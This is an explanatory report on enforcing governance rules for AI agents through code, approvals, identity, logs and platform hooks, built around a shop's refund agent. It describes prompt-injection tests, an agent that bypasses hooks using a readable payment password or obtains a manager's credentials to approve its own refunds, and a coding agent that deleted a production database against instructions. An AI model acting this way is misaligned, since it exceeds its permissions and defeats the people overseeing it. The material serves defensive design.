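Hamer and colleagues compared four methods for mapping attacks to security tasks: chaining existing mappings, asking a language model, working through a related framework and reading reports of real attacks. The methods produced 4,458 different candidate pairs. Agreement between the methods was 0.1, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept only the 251 pairs that at least three methods had found. Later, two researchers independently judged 437 of the remaining candidates and reached an agreement of 0.85. This is much higher, but their task was easier because they only had to accept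 or reject pairs on a short list filtered by earlier work.

Some high agreement figures are little better than chance. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) had earlier reported 97% to 100% agreement between links based on text similarity and two published sets of references. The measure counted a success whenever two items shared any one of ten broad domains, and each item's links covered about half of those domains. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, they still scored 97% to 98%, so the paper withdraws the earlier figures as validation.

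A stricter test of Farinha's hand-made mappings gave a more believable result. It used 138 pairs of items that NIST's guide to secure software development treats as related. Both items had the same main objective in Farinha's model in 42.8% of the pairs, which is less than half but far above the 8.7% for shuffled pairs. One person made all the mappings and had used an earlier run of the test to correct some of them, so a second person's mappings might well match NIST's pairings less often.

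Language models can produce a complete crosswalk in minutes. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five models rate the similarity of policy documents from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics. On two pairs of documents, three human experts mostly agreed with one another, while the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The experts worked from summaries that a model had prepared, so the study didn't test whether they would have extracted the same content themselves. The models were open-weight ones from 2025, and the best current models may do better.

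In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) had a model sort 20 AICM controls by function, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. Its agreement with a human expert was 0.85 after correction for chance, which would satisfy many companies. But it told apart only three of eight pairs of controls with similar wording and different functions. In the shop, such a pair might be "test whether planted instructions can deceive the refund agent" and "stop planted instructions from reaching the refund agent". A model that confuses them could report a protection where the shop has only a test. The model's classifications also changed in about a fifth of cases when Voicu rephrased a control without changing its meaning. For 11 controls, Voicu could compare the result with a chain of published mappings, and the two agreed on seven. The comparison doesn't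 show which was wrong on the other four.

The Art of Service reviewed 23,003 mappings in its own catalogue that came from one automated process and rejected 12,944 (56%), including some that customers had already paid for. A common mistake was to match a control that requires a policy with one that carries the policy out. The vendor sells the corrected mappings, so it benefits from making the old method look bad, but few vendors publish their errors.

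Simple software checks can remove some of these mistakes. In *AspisAI* (2026), a model proposes relations between standards, and code accepts a proposal only if both requirements exist, the type of relation is allowed and the result is consistent with NIST's published references. The first two checks should catch invented requirements and relation types. The third is weaker because many of NIST's references pair requirements without stating how they relate, so they can't show whether a proposed "equal" should have been "intersects".

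Voicu advises builders who want to rely on a crosswalk to have a qualified person independently classify 20 to 30 controls, chosen to cover every category, and compare the results. Builders should add any pair of controls they plan to use as a reason to skip work, starting with the approval of refunds, and read both original texts wherever the two classifications differ.

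## Turning a written requirement into a check that software can perform

The frameworks and crosswalks give the shop's builder a list of written requirements, but software can't run most of them as they stand. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey of how people enforce policies on generative AI, excludes laws such as the EU AI Act from its definition of an enforceable policy, because someone has to break them down into smaller rules before a machine can enforce them. Much the same is true of the controls in the frameworks.

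### Seven steps from sentence to check

| Step | What the builder settles | The refund approval |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | The text and where it comes from | "A person approves high-value refunds" |
| Specific claim | What must be true of this system | No customer receives more than $100 in 30 days unless a manager approves the payment that crosses the limit |
| Enforcement point | Where software can still stop the action | Just before the call to the payment tool |
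| Machine-readable rule | The condition, the facts it uses and the verdict | Pay only if the customer's total stays within the limit or a manager has approved this payment |
| Test | Cases that should pass and cases that should not | One $60 refund passes, a second one waits, and a note claiming approval makes no difference |
| Evidence | The record that each decision leaves | The amount, the total so far, the verdict, and the manager's account |
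| Named owner | Who may change the rule and answers for it | The shop's finance manager |

The choice of specific claim can change how many violations a check finds. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines an airline's policy that customers must confirm changes to their bookings. If each "yes" covers one change, an agent with only written instructions broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something. If one "yes" covers every change the agent has just listed, the figure for the same conversations is 36.8%. Programming can't settle which reading the airline meant. The shop has the same problem when a manager approves "the refunds for this order", so the owner should choose a reading before anyone writes code.

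An agent must not be able to bypass the check. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks agents' actions against formal rules. They guarantee that it enforces the rules if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and the facts supplied to it are true. If the refund agent holds the password to the payment account, it could pay without going through the check, so the orchestration software should hold the password instead.

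Yu and colleagues' software takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. The shop should be stricter about approvals, because the user is the customer. Only a record from the manager's own account should count, as in the sample overlay entry.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition holds. If the fact needed to check the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition stops it. In the earlier case of the $4,000 refund, the builder had left the threshold blank. The rule "hold refunds above the limit" could let that payment out, whereas "pay only if the total is within a stated limit" would hold every refund, and someone would notice the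 problem within hours.

Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum bundle of evidence for any action that changes something outside the system. It contains the identity and authority of whoever acted, the version of the rule and its result, the state of the data at the time, the exact action proposed, the outcome with any exception, an identifier for the outside effect (here, the payment number), and a link to the full trace. With this bundle, the shop could show that a manager approved a particular $90 payment when the customer had already received $90. Koch and Wellbrock expect such records to make disputes cheaper to resolve, but nobody has tested that yet.

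### Which requirements software can decide

Koch and Wellbrock also offer a test for whether a requirement belongs in the running system. Can software observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule crisp enough to decide automatically? Is there time to step in without defeating the task? If all three answers are yes, the requirement is a candidate for a live check. Applied to the shop, the test gives roughly this:

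| Class | Example | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Decided at the moment of action | Refunds above $100 to one customer need approval | The orchestration software |
| Settled at design time | The model's developer doesn't train on the shop's customer data | The contract and the choice of supplier |
| Only people can judge | It is acceptable to let agents handle complaints from bereaved customers | The shop's management |

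The test also covers whether logs could later show what happened. This helps with requirements that software can't enforce in time, such as "managers read the complaint before approving". An auditor could at least find a manager who approved forty refunds in four minutes and so probably didn't read the complaints. Koch and Wellbrock have not yet checked whether different people would sort the same requirements the same way.

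Software can check a large share of written requirements, at least for agents with a narrow job. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the written policies of three benchmarks and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was 82% for customer service, 94% for an in-car assistant and 60% for medical records. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the name of the person cancelling it.

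The remaining requirements concerned tone, made-up information, following the steps of a procedure in order, and common sense. The 74% shouldn't be applied to a whole control framework, because the researchers set aside requirements that no behaviour of the agent could fulfil, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently, and frameworks have many of these. In addition, a language model wrote the medical policy.

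Kang, Yu and Hwang (*PolicyGuard*, 2026) seem to reach a less encouraging result on the same customer-service benchmark. They found that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results, so software can't check them by looking at the proposed call alone. Much of the difference comes from what each team allowed the builder to change. Hong and colleagues count "the customer must confirm" as enforceable because software can show a fixed confirmation prompt, which removes the need to interpret the chat. The shop can do the same by giving managers an approval button.

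Sometimes this kind of redesign changes the requirement. One of the airline's rules is that the agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could enforce a cruder version, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble" would not get any. They rightly call this choice an engineering decision, and the owner of the requirement should make it.

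### Policies on paths

As in the example of the three $60 refunds, a check that uses only the proposed call will sometimes be wrong. Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose half of all $90 calls are first refunds, which the policy allows, and half are unapproved second refunds, which it forbids. Without the history, a check's best estimate is a 50% chance that each call complies, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. With the history, the error is zero. In general, the extra error from leaving out the history is the variance in the chance of compliance across the histories that lead to the same call, averaged over calls. More computation on the call alone can't reduce it.

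Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define policies on the whole sequence of steps that an agent takes, which they call the execution path. Their notation is as follows:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, with its registered details | The refund agent |
| sᵢ = (τᵢ, d_in,i, d_out,i) | Step number i, made up of its type τᵢ, its input and its output | A payment call, "$90 to this customer", "paid" |
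| P = (s₁, …, sₙ) | The execution path, all n steps of one task | Everything from the complaint to the final reply |
| Pᵢ = (s₁, …, sᵢ) | The partial path, the steps completed so far | One $90 refund already paid |
| s\* = (τ\*, d_in\*) | The proposed next action, which has a type and an input but no output yet | A second $90 refund |
| Σ | Shared state, facts recorded across all agents | Refunds that other agents have paid |
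| J | The set of policies in force | All the shop's rules |
| πⱼ | Policy number j in that set | The $100 rule |

Each policy is a function of four inputs that returns a number from 0 to 1:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The number is the probability that carrying out s\* would violate policy j. The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision later. A component called the Policy Engine combines the numbers into a score for the step, where ∏ⱼ means multiplying over all policies in J:

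vᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ))

A decision function, δ, turns vᵢ into a verdict. "Pass" lets the action go ahead. "Steer" pauses it, for example to give the agent a hint or ask a person for approval. "Block" prevents it and ends the task.

Access control, which limits each agent to certain tools, fits this scheme as a policy that uses only A and the type of action and returns 0 or 1. Instructions in a prompt don't fit because they make some paths less likely but never evaluate a proposed action, so they can't stop an agent that ignores them.

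The paper's contribution is conceptual, and it reports no implementation or experimental results of its own. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company two of the authors belong to, but gives no measurements. The product uses its scores as signs of severity because nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations.

The formula for vᵢ gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent, and the risks of two policies about refunds often won't be. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that many small scores can combine into a large one. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a vᵢ of 0.65, which could stop an action that no single policy would stop. Neither problem arises for rules that return only 0 or 1, like the shop's.

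The paper defines the organisation's aim as getting as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping expected violations within a budget, B. The aim needs both parts because a system that blocks everything has no violations but does no work. The paper measures violations by the score at the last step of each task, which seems a mistake. If the refund agent wrongly pays $180 and then sends a polite goodbye, the goodbye violates nothing, so the final score could be zero unless some policy carries the earlier violation forward.

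### Three refunds of $90

Here are two versions of the shop's rule. In both, `approved` is true only if a manager's account has approved this particular payment.

```
LIMIT = 100

per_call(refund):
    if refund.amount <= LIMIT or approved(refund): pay
    else: hold for a manager

running_total(refund, path):
    paid = sum of refunds in path to refund.customer
    if paid + refund.amount <= LIMIT or approved(refund): pay
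    else: hold for a manager
```

A customer asks for three $90 refunds in one conversation:

| Request | Per-call check | Running-total check |
|---|---|---|
| First $90 | Pays (total $90) | Pays (total $90) |
| Second $90 | Pays (total $180) | Holds, because the total would be $180 |
| Third $90 | Pays (total $270) | Holds, whatever the manager decided about the second |

In the notation above, the running-total rule returns 1 when s\* is a refund that would take the total in Pᵢ past $100 without approval, and 0 otherwise. When it returns 1, the right verdict is "steer", since the customer may well deserve the money.

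Yu and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated bank, where the text it read contained planted instructions. Software allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. In one task the user had only asked a question, but the agent sent $40,000 to a known payee in four instalments of $10,000. The software had no rule about totals, so it allowed all four payments.

The running total can also miss refunds, because a path covers only one task. A customer who gets three $90 refunds in separate conversations creates three paths, each with a total of $90. The shop's limit applies over 30 days, so the check has to take its total from Σ, or more simply from the shop's payment records.

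### What the running total leaves open

The check doesn't test whether a refund was deserved, so a single $90 refund for a vase that arrived intact passes. Software could confirm that the order exists, that the vase was delivered and that the claim came in time. A person still has to judge whether to believe the customer, and for small sums the shop may reasonably decide that this isn't worth anyone's time.

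A rule can check that an approval step took place, but not that the approver understood the request. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a reviewer with a lot of text and little time may approve a request without scrutinizing it, and that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching the approval stage through a series of innocent-looking steps. The shop could show managers the order, the amount and the customer's earlier refunds on one screen. It could also enforce a minimum reading time, though managers may not spend that time reading.

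Suppose the shop adds a second refund agent that shares the first one's budget, and both receive a $90 request from the same customer at the same time. Each agent's check shows $0 refunded so far, so both pay, and the customer gets $180 even though the rule is written correctly. Kyvvu's product has a similar weakness because its shared record updates with a delay and may miss violations when many agents run at once. The usual remedy is to check the total and reserve the money in a single operation, so that the second check includes the $90 already reserved. If the payment fails, the software must release the reserved money.

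When one agent delegates to another, the second agent has its own path, and Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much of that path should count in the first agent's record.

### When a model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several teams have language models translate the policy. Yu and colleagues had a fairly small model translate each policy five times, kept the rules that appeared in most of the translations, and used ordinary code to look for rules that couldn't work. The model didn't invent any tools, but it made many other mistakes. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could get past this step. Its rules for the airline required the customer's confirmation even to look up a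 flight.

The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate run without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of error, so a better model is unlikely to remove the need for checking.

Some rules run correctly as code but misstate the policy. A telecom company's policy was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. They found that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully. The shop can do the same with last month's refunds. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend running a new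 rule for a while in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked.

Palumbo and colleagues check whether every relevant requirement has a rule and whether every rule has a basis in the text. The first check matters because a missing rule causes no visible errors. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 21 of the 40 violations that got through fell under two clauses that the model had never turned into rules.

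### Instructions, rules and judges

The builder has three main ways to apply a requirement while the agents run: tell the model about it, enforce it in code outside the model, or have a second model judge each action. Most of the measurements come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy.

Instructions in the prompt are the easiest control to add and the least reliable. Baracaldo calls them "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. When Hong and colleagues put the rules only in the prompt, agents broke at least one code-enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On airline tasks, the figure was 52% for GPT-4o and 20% for the newer GPT-5. Today's models probably do better, but a shop with thousands of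 refunds a week would notice even a 1% failure rate.

Enforcing the rules in code necessarily eliminated those violations, because the same rules blocked the calls and defined the violations. The more informative result is that the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because they could use the error messages to see what to fix. In tests by Palumbo and colleagues with three leading models, enforcement in code raised the success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% and made little difference in retail. A typical decision took less than a millisecond, and the typical task took at most 7% longer.

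Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, which is a fairer test. Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Part of the airline result comes from the agent making fewer changes (116 instead of 353), but it also completed somewhat more tasks.

Rules can block legitimate work that resembles an attack. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read. On this benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues' rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues' rules reduced task success by 8 points in banking and by as many as 76 elsewhere. Their rules treat any recipient the user didn't name as untrusted, so they block payment of a genuine bill whose account number appears only on the bill.

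A second model can read the conversation, which suits requirements that depend on what somebody said. Kang and colleagues compared such a judge with code that uses only the details of the proposed call. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts:

| Agent's model | No outside check | Code that uses only the call | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
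| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code did badly because it blocked too much, including more than 70% of each agent's state-changing calls. The judge's gains are less certain than they look, since several of the single-model results could be due to chance and the gain in retail and telecom was only about one point. GPT 5.4 gained 4 points when asked to check its own work, compared with 12 when a separate judge checked it. Using a cheaper judge reduced the 12-point gain to 6 and cut the cost per attempt by about 13%.

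This comparison used a weak kind of code. Yu and colleagues' rules also use the history, including whether the customer confirmed, and they did about as well as a judge modelled on Kang and colleagues'. The judge lengthened the average task by 74%, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while the rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. A small local model used as the judge did clearly worse than the rules.

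Judges also get plain facts wrong. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of calls and examined 77 cases where it disagreed with their hand-written rules. In 30 of them, the records showed that the judge was wrong, for instance when it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier fell outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, mostly about how much one "yes" covers, and in 3 the rules had missed a real violation.

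The most worrying test for the shop is one in which simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request. Without these claims, Kang and colleagues' judge had secured a correct result in every attempt on all 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. With them, it did so on only 21 tasks, which was still better than the 18 the agent managed alone. A rule that accepts approvals only from a manager's account rejects such claims however they are worded.

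The $100 limit therefore belongs in code. A judge could read the complaints behind smaller refunds and send doubtful ones to a manager, since a mistake there costs at most $100 per customer. But neither check would catch a refund agent that fails to tell a refused customer how to appeal, because both run only when the agent acts. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses such omissions by turning the policy into a map of the whole procedure. Whenever the customer writes, a second model uses the map to remind the agent of the remaining steps.

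## Where agent platforms enforce and record controls

The $100 rule is now a piece of code, and the builder has to decide where it runs and what record it leaves. Suppose a customer who received a $90 refund last week writes that a lamp from the same order arrived broken, and asks for another $90. The orchestrator passes the complaint to the refund agent, which proposes a payment. On a well-built platform, the proposed payment then goes through six steps:

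| Step | What happens | Kind of requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and authority | The refund agent presents its own credential, valid only for this complaint | Access control | Which agent acted, for whom, and with what permissions |
| 2. Policy decision | Software adds the new $90 to the earlier $90 and holds the payment | The shop's own limit | The version of the rule, the facts it used and the verdict |
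| 3. Human approval | A manager reads the complaint and approves | Human oversight | The manager's account, the time and what the screen showed |
| 4. Execution | The payment tool runs where it can reach only the payment provider | Containment | The exact call, the payment number and any blocked connections |
| 5. Log | The software links the records from the earlier steps | Record-keeping | A log that an outsider can check for tampering |
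| 6. Rollback or shutdown | The shop reclaims the money if the lamp was intact, or cuts the agent off if it misbehaves | Incident response | The reversal, the time it took to stop the agent and the results of drills |

A weakness at one step can undermine the others. For example, if the agents share a password, even a detailed log can't show which of them asked for the money.

### Identity and delegated authority

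An agent's identity is the account or certificate by which other software recognises it, and its delegated authority is what it may do on someone else's behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. NIST's questions included what information an agent's identity should carry and whether the identity should be permanent or last for one task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

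The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. This rules out a personal shopping assistant that the customer sends to handle the dispute over the lamp.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, reports that many people give agents access by handing over their own passwords. Others use permanent keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived, cover only what the task needs and work only with the intended service. Builders can already do much of this with existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0 for delegating access and SPIFFE for giving each running program an identity.

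Each agent should also have less authority than the agent that delegated to it. The shop's orchestrator might have authority over the whole complaint, while the refund agent may propose refunds only on this order and the records agent has no access to payments.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, the small files that carry such permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the blog series, followed on 27 October. NIST had said it would cover the principles needed for durable agent design. The tenets are blog advice, so an auditor has no basis for failing a company against them. The project's formal publications are still to come.

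Even good identity management wouldn't show whether the note about a manager's approval was true, because a correctly identified agent can pass on a customer's lie.

### Two specifications with the same initials

Each agent framework has its own enforcement points, called hooks, so a company that uses several frameworks has to write the $100 rule several times. Two projects, both with the initials ACS, aim to fix this.

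OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how platforms expose their hooks and how safety policies use them. It calls for agents to be "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable". OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, which OWASP marks as a work in progress, describes the same three properties in more detail. OWASP doesn't explain how the two standards relate, so the details that follow are attributed to the *Agent Observability Standard*.

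Its runtime hooks cover the start of an agent's work, messages, tool calls, knowledge base searches and memory writes. A separate service can refuse the action at each hook, and can change the action at most of them. In OWASP's example, an agent requests every field for every customer, and the service reduces the query to the names and ID numbers of 100 customers. The memory hook would be particularly useful to the shop because it could stop the records agent from storing a customer's claim as a fact.

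The standard also specifies structured traces that record an agent's steps. The traces extend the OpenTelemetry and OCSF formats, so existing monitoring tools could read them.

The third part is an inventory called an agent bill of materials. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* lists what it should contain, including the agent's models, tools, memory and sources of knowledge. The inventory has to be updated while the agent runs, because an agent may discover a new tool during a task. For example, the refund agent might find a second payment tool. OWASP plans to support three existing inventory formats. One has a working draft, and the other two are marked "Help wanted".

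Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a different project and comes with working software. It is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package for policy enforcement, identity, sandboxing and audit. The specification defines eight points at which the orchestration software can ask for a decision: the start and end of a session, the input and final output, and before and after each call to a model or a tool. At each point the orchestration software sends a snapshot of the facts. For the lamp, it might contain this:

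```
point:                      before a tool call
tool:                       refund
customer:                   C-118
amount:                     90
refunded in last 30 days:   90
manager's approval:         none
```

The policy software returns one of five verdicts: allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, escalate it to someone for approval, or transform it, for example by removing personal data from a reply. Here it should escalate. The verdicts are deterministic, and an error in the policy software leads to a denial.

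The builder has to supply the policy software's data and make sure its verdicts are carried out. According to Microsoft's announcement, the snapshot must contain anything a policy needs to know about earlier events, so the running total has to come from the shop's own software. If a faulty database query supplies $0 instead of $90, the policy software can't detect the mistake and will apply the rule to the wrong number. The orchestration software has to carry out the verdict because the policy software can't stop a payment by itself.

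The specification can also restrict where information goes. Microsoft gives the example of a credential that is harmless when an agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The builder labels data by its source and gives each tool a clearance, and the policy compares the two. The shop could label everything a customer writes and refuse to accept it as proof of approval. This works only while the label stays attached. If the software drops it when the records agent summarises the complaint, the customer's claim will look like a staff record.

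| | OWASP | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Version | None on the page for the control standard | 0.3.1-beta in the announcement; now the policy layer of toolkit version 5.0 |
| What exists | Descriptions of hooks, traces and the inventory, with sample code | Software in public preview, for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust |
| What is unfinished | The observability standard as a whole, including all three inventory formats | The general release, before which interfaces may change |
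| Hook for memory | Yes | None of its own, though a memory write made through a tool would pass the tool hook |
| List of components | Changes as the agent changes | A list of tools in the policy file |

Microsoft has already changed the details of its specification once. The announcement had four verdicts and treated removing sensitive text as a separate effect, but the toolkit's version makes it a fifth verdict. Builders who adopt the specification now will probably have to rewrite some policies.

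Neither project can govern an action that doesn't pass through a hook. If the refund agent can run code and the payment password is in a file it can read, it could write a short program that contacts the payment provider directly, and the refund wouldn't appear in the log. The builder should therefore keep the password away from the agent and also block the agent's access to the network.

### Approval

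An escalated payment waits for a person's decision, and platforms make it easy to send people more such requests. NIST warns of consent fatigue and compares it with an attack on sign-in systems in which criminals send a victim so many login prompts that the victim approves one. Frequent agent requests can wear people down in the same way without any attacker, because clicking "allow" is the quickest way to resume the work, and the record will still show that a person approved each action.

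Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, try to turn this into a condition that engineers can test. They borrow a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with. Applied to agents, it becomes:

human variety × amplification ≥ agents' variety at peak

Human variety is the range of situations the overseers can handle, and amplification is how far software extends that range, for instance by filtering and grouping cases. Variety seems hard to measure in practice, but workload is a rough substitute. A shop manager who receives forty requests an hour has 90 seconds for each. If a proper review takes three minutes, the software has to remove half the requests or the shop needs a second manager.

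The paper concludes from this principle that human oversight without such help fails structurally. That seems too strong for a shop with five large refunds a day, but plausible for a bank.

One remedy NIST mentions is an approved "flight plan", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. The manager could approve up to $180 for this order and not be asked again. This reduces interruptions but again raises the question of how much one approval covers, so the plan should state an amount, an order and an expiry date.

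An agent may also ask a person for information during a task, and NIST points out that it could use this to request a password. If the refund agent obtained the manager's password, it could approve its own refunds, and the evidence from step 3 would show nothing wrong. Managers should therefore approve payments on a screen that agents can't control, and never give credentials to an agent.

### Execution, logs and shutdown

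After approval, the payment tool should run in an environment with few permissions. NIST is especially concerned about agents that run on an employee's computer under that employee's account, because they can do everything the employee can and other systems can't distinguish the two. It suggests running these agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. For the shop, the important restriction is on network access. If the payment tool can reach only the payment provider, a deceived agent can't use it to send customer records elsewhere. This wouldn't prevent a wrong refund, because the refund goes to an approved destination.

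The log then has to hold enough to reconstruct the event. By default, Microsoft's policy software records the decision, a reason code, the name of the policy and the time taken, but not prompts, tool arguments or model output. This protects customers' data, but it leaves the amount and the recipient out of the default record of an escalated refund. The minimum evidence that Koch and Wellbrock propose includes the exact action, so the shop would need a second, better-protected record for the missing details. OWASP's sample traces include tool parameters and the agent's reasoning, which makes disputes easier to resolve but a leaked log more harmful.

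Several platforms protect logs with a hash chain. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone later changes a logged amount from $90 to $9, the fingerprints no longer match. A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged. Someone who controls the whole log could also change an entry and rebuild the chain without being detected, unless a recent fingerprint is stored somewhere else.

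Rollback can't always undo an action's effects. Software can restore an earlier version of a database, but once the shop has paid a customer, it has to request the money back, and the customer may have spent it. Most of the protection for payments therefore has to come before execution.

Shutting down an agent has to include revoking its credentials as well as stopping its program. If the shop stops the refund agent but its token remains valid until midnight, any program with a copy can continue to pay refunds. Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* makes the fair criticism that NIST's February paper leaves out revoking access at the end of an agent's life. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, does treat identity as something to manage throughout an agent's lifecycle. Microsoft's "agent_shutdown" point is for checks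 at the normal end of a session, not for emergency stops.

### AAGATE

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, combine nearly all these steps in one open-source design and assign its components to the four functions of the NIST AI RMF:

| Function | Main components |
|---|---|
| Govern | Signed software, verified identities for every component, and policies in machine-readable form |
| Map | A single gateway for all external actions, and a registry of agents and their abilities |
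| Measure | Monitors that score unusual behaviour, and a decision tree that chooses a response |
| Manage | A second agent, with a different model, that re-examines planned actions, and a switch that cuts off network access |

The gateway is the best idea in the design because the network blocks outgoing traffic from everything else, so an agent can't reach outside services without it. In the shop, the refund agent would send its request to the gateway, which would check the policy, make the payment and log both the request and the response. This solves much of the problem of actions that bypass hooks, but the gateway becomes a component that must not fail.

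Nobody has shown how well AAGATE works. The paper includes screenshots of a first working version but reports no experiments, attack tests or measurements, including any timing of its "millisecond kill-switch". The design also uses language models to translate laws and standards into policy code. When other researchers tested that method, the models produced many rules that blocked legitimate work or misstated the policy. Optional cryptographic proofs would let outsiders verify that logged incidents stayed within a set limit, but they can't establish that every incident was logged.

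AAGATE's components fit NIST's functions more loosely than the table suggests. A gateway's log shows which services the agents contacted, but NIST's Map function also covers what the system is for and whom it affects. A shop could install all of AAGATE without considering what happens to customers when it refuses them refunds.

The paper's crosswalk also needs checking before anyone uses it. It cites clauses 8.5, 8.6 and 8.7 of ISO/IEC 42001, but clause 8 ends at 8.4. A checklist described as addressing OWASP's top ten risks for language models omits two of them and adds three others from the researchers' own earlier work. One of the two is "excessive agency", a surprising omission for a platform that governs agents.

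### Microsoft's mapping to OWASP's risks

Microsoft's toolkit is further along than AAGATE. At the launch in April, Microsoft (2026) advertised evidence collection for all ten of OWASP's agentic risk categories. Microsoft's own risk-by-risk assessment, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, reports "full" coverage of eight, "partial" coverage of three and no gaps.

A risk counts as covered if the toolkit contains a relevant mechanism. The evidence is the names of source files, functions and rules, with no test results, so a reader can't tell how many attacks a mechanism stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. Some rules belong to a static reviewer, a program that reads a builder's code and flags missing protections. A warning about a missing control helps a careful builder, but it is much weaker evidence that a risk is covered than the control itself.

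| Risk | Rating | What the rating rests on | What it would mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Full | A filter that blocks messages containing listed patterns | It could catch a known attack phrase, but hardly "head office has already agreed to this" |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Full | Mainly the removal of personal data from messages | The refund agent could still use access it shouldn't have |
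| Unexpected code execution | Full | Checks on source code for unsafe functions | Of little importance if the agents can't run code |
| Cascading failures | Full | A limit on tool calls, and a breaker that trips after repeated failures | A run of wrong refunds might never trip the breaker, because each payment succeeds |
| Memory poisoning | Partial | A hash chain that shows later tampering | A false note that the records agent stored normally would pass |
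| Human trust exploitation | Partial | Logs that a reviewer can check | The manager gets a record afterwards but no help before approving |

Some of the "full" ratings are therefore generous. The evidence cited for cascading failures is a rule that flags a missing breaker and a function that limits the rate of calls. It doesn't include the breaker's code, although the April launch post lists breakers among the toolkit's features.

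Microsoft is more open about the "partial" ratings. It admits that the toolkit doesn't inventory software components or scan for vulnerable ones, and that it has no protected area for agents' memory and no built-in approval workflow. The shop needs protected memory and an approval workflow more than almost anything else on the list. The newer policy layer may have narrowed the approval gap, since it can escalate an action to an approval system, but the builder still has to make sure such a system exists and managers can use it.

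The page also describes two incidents in which the function meant to verify another agent's identity always returned "true". Programmers often write such placeholders and intend to replace them later. The static reviewer now flags this mistake. In both cases the risk had been named and the software had a check, so an inventory of features would have shown nothing wrong. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing the mistake.

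In a disclaimer at the top of the page, Microsoft describes the mapping as "an internal self-assessment" and "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit", and tells organisations to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors. A builder who forwards the table to a customer as proof of compliance is therefore using it in a way Microsoft expressly rules out.

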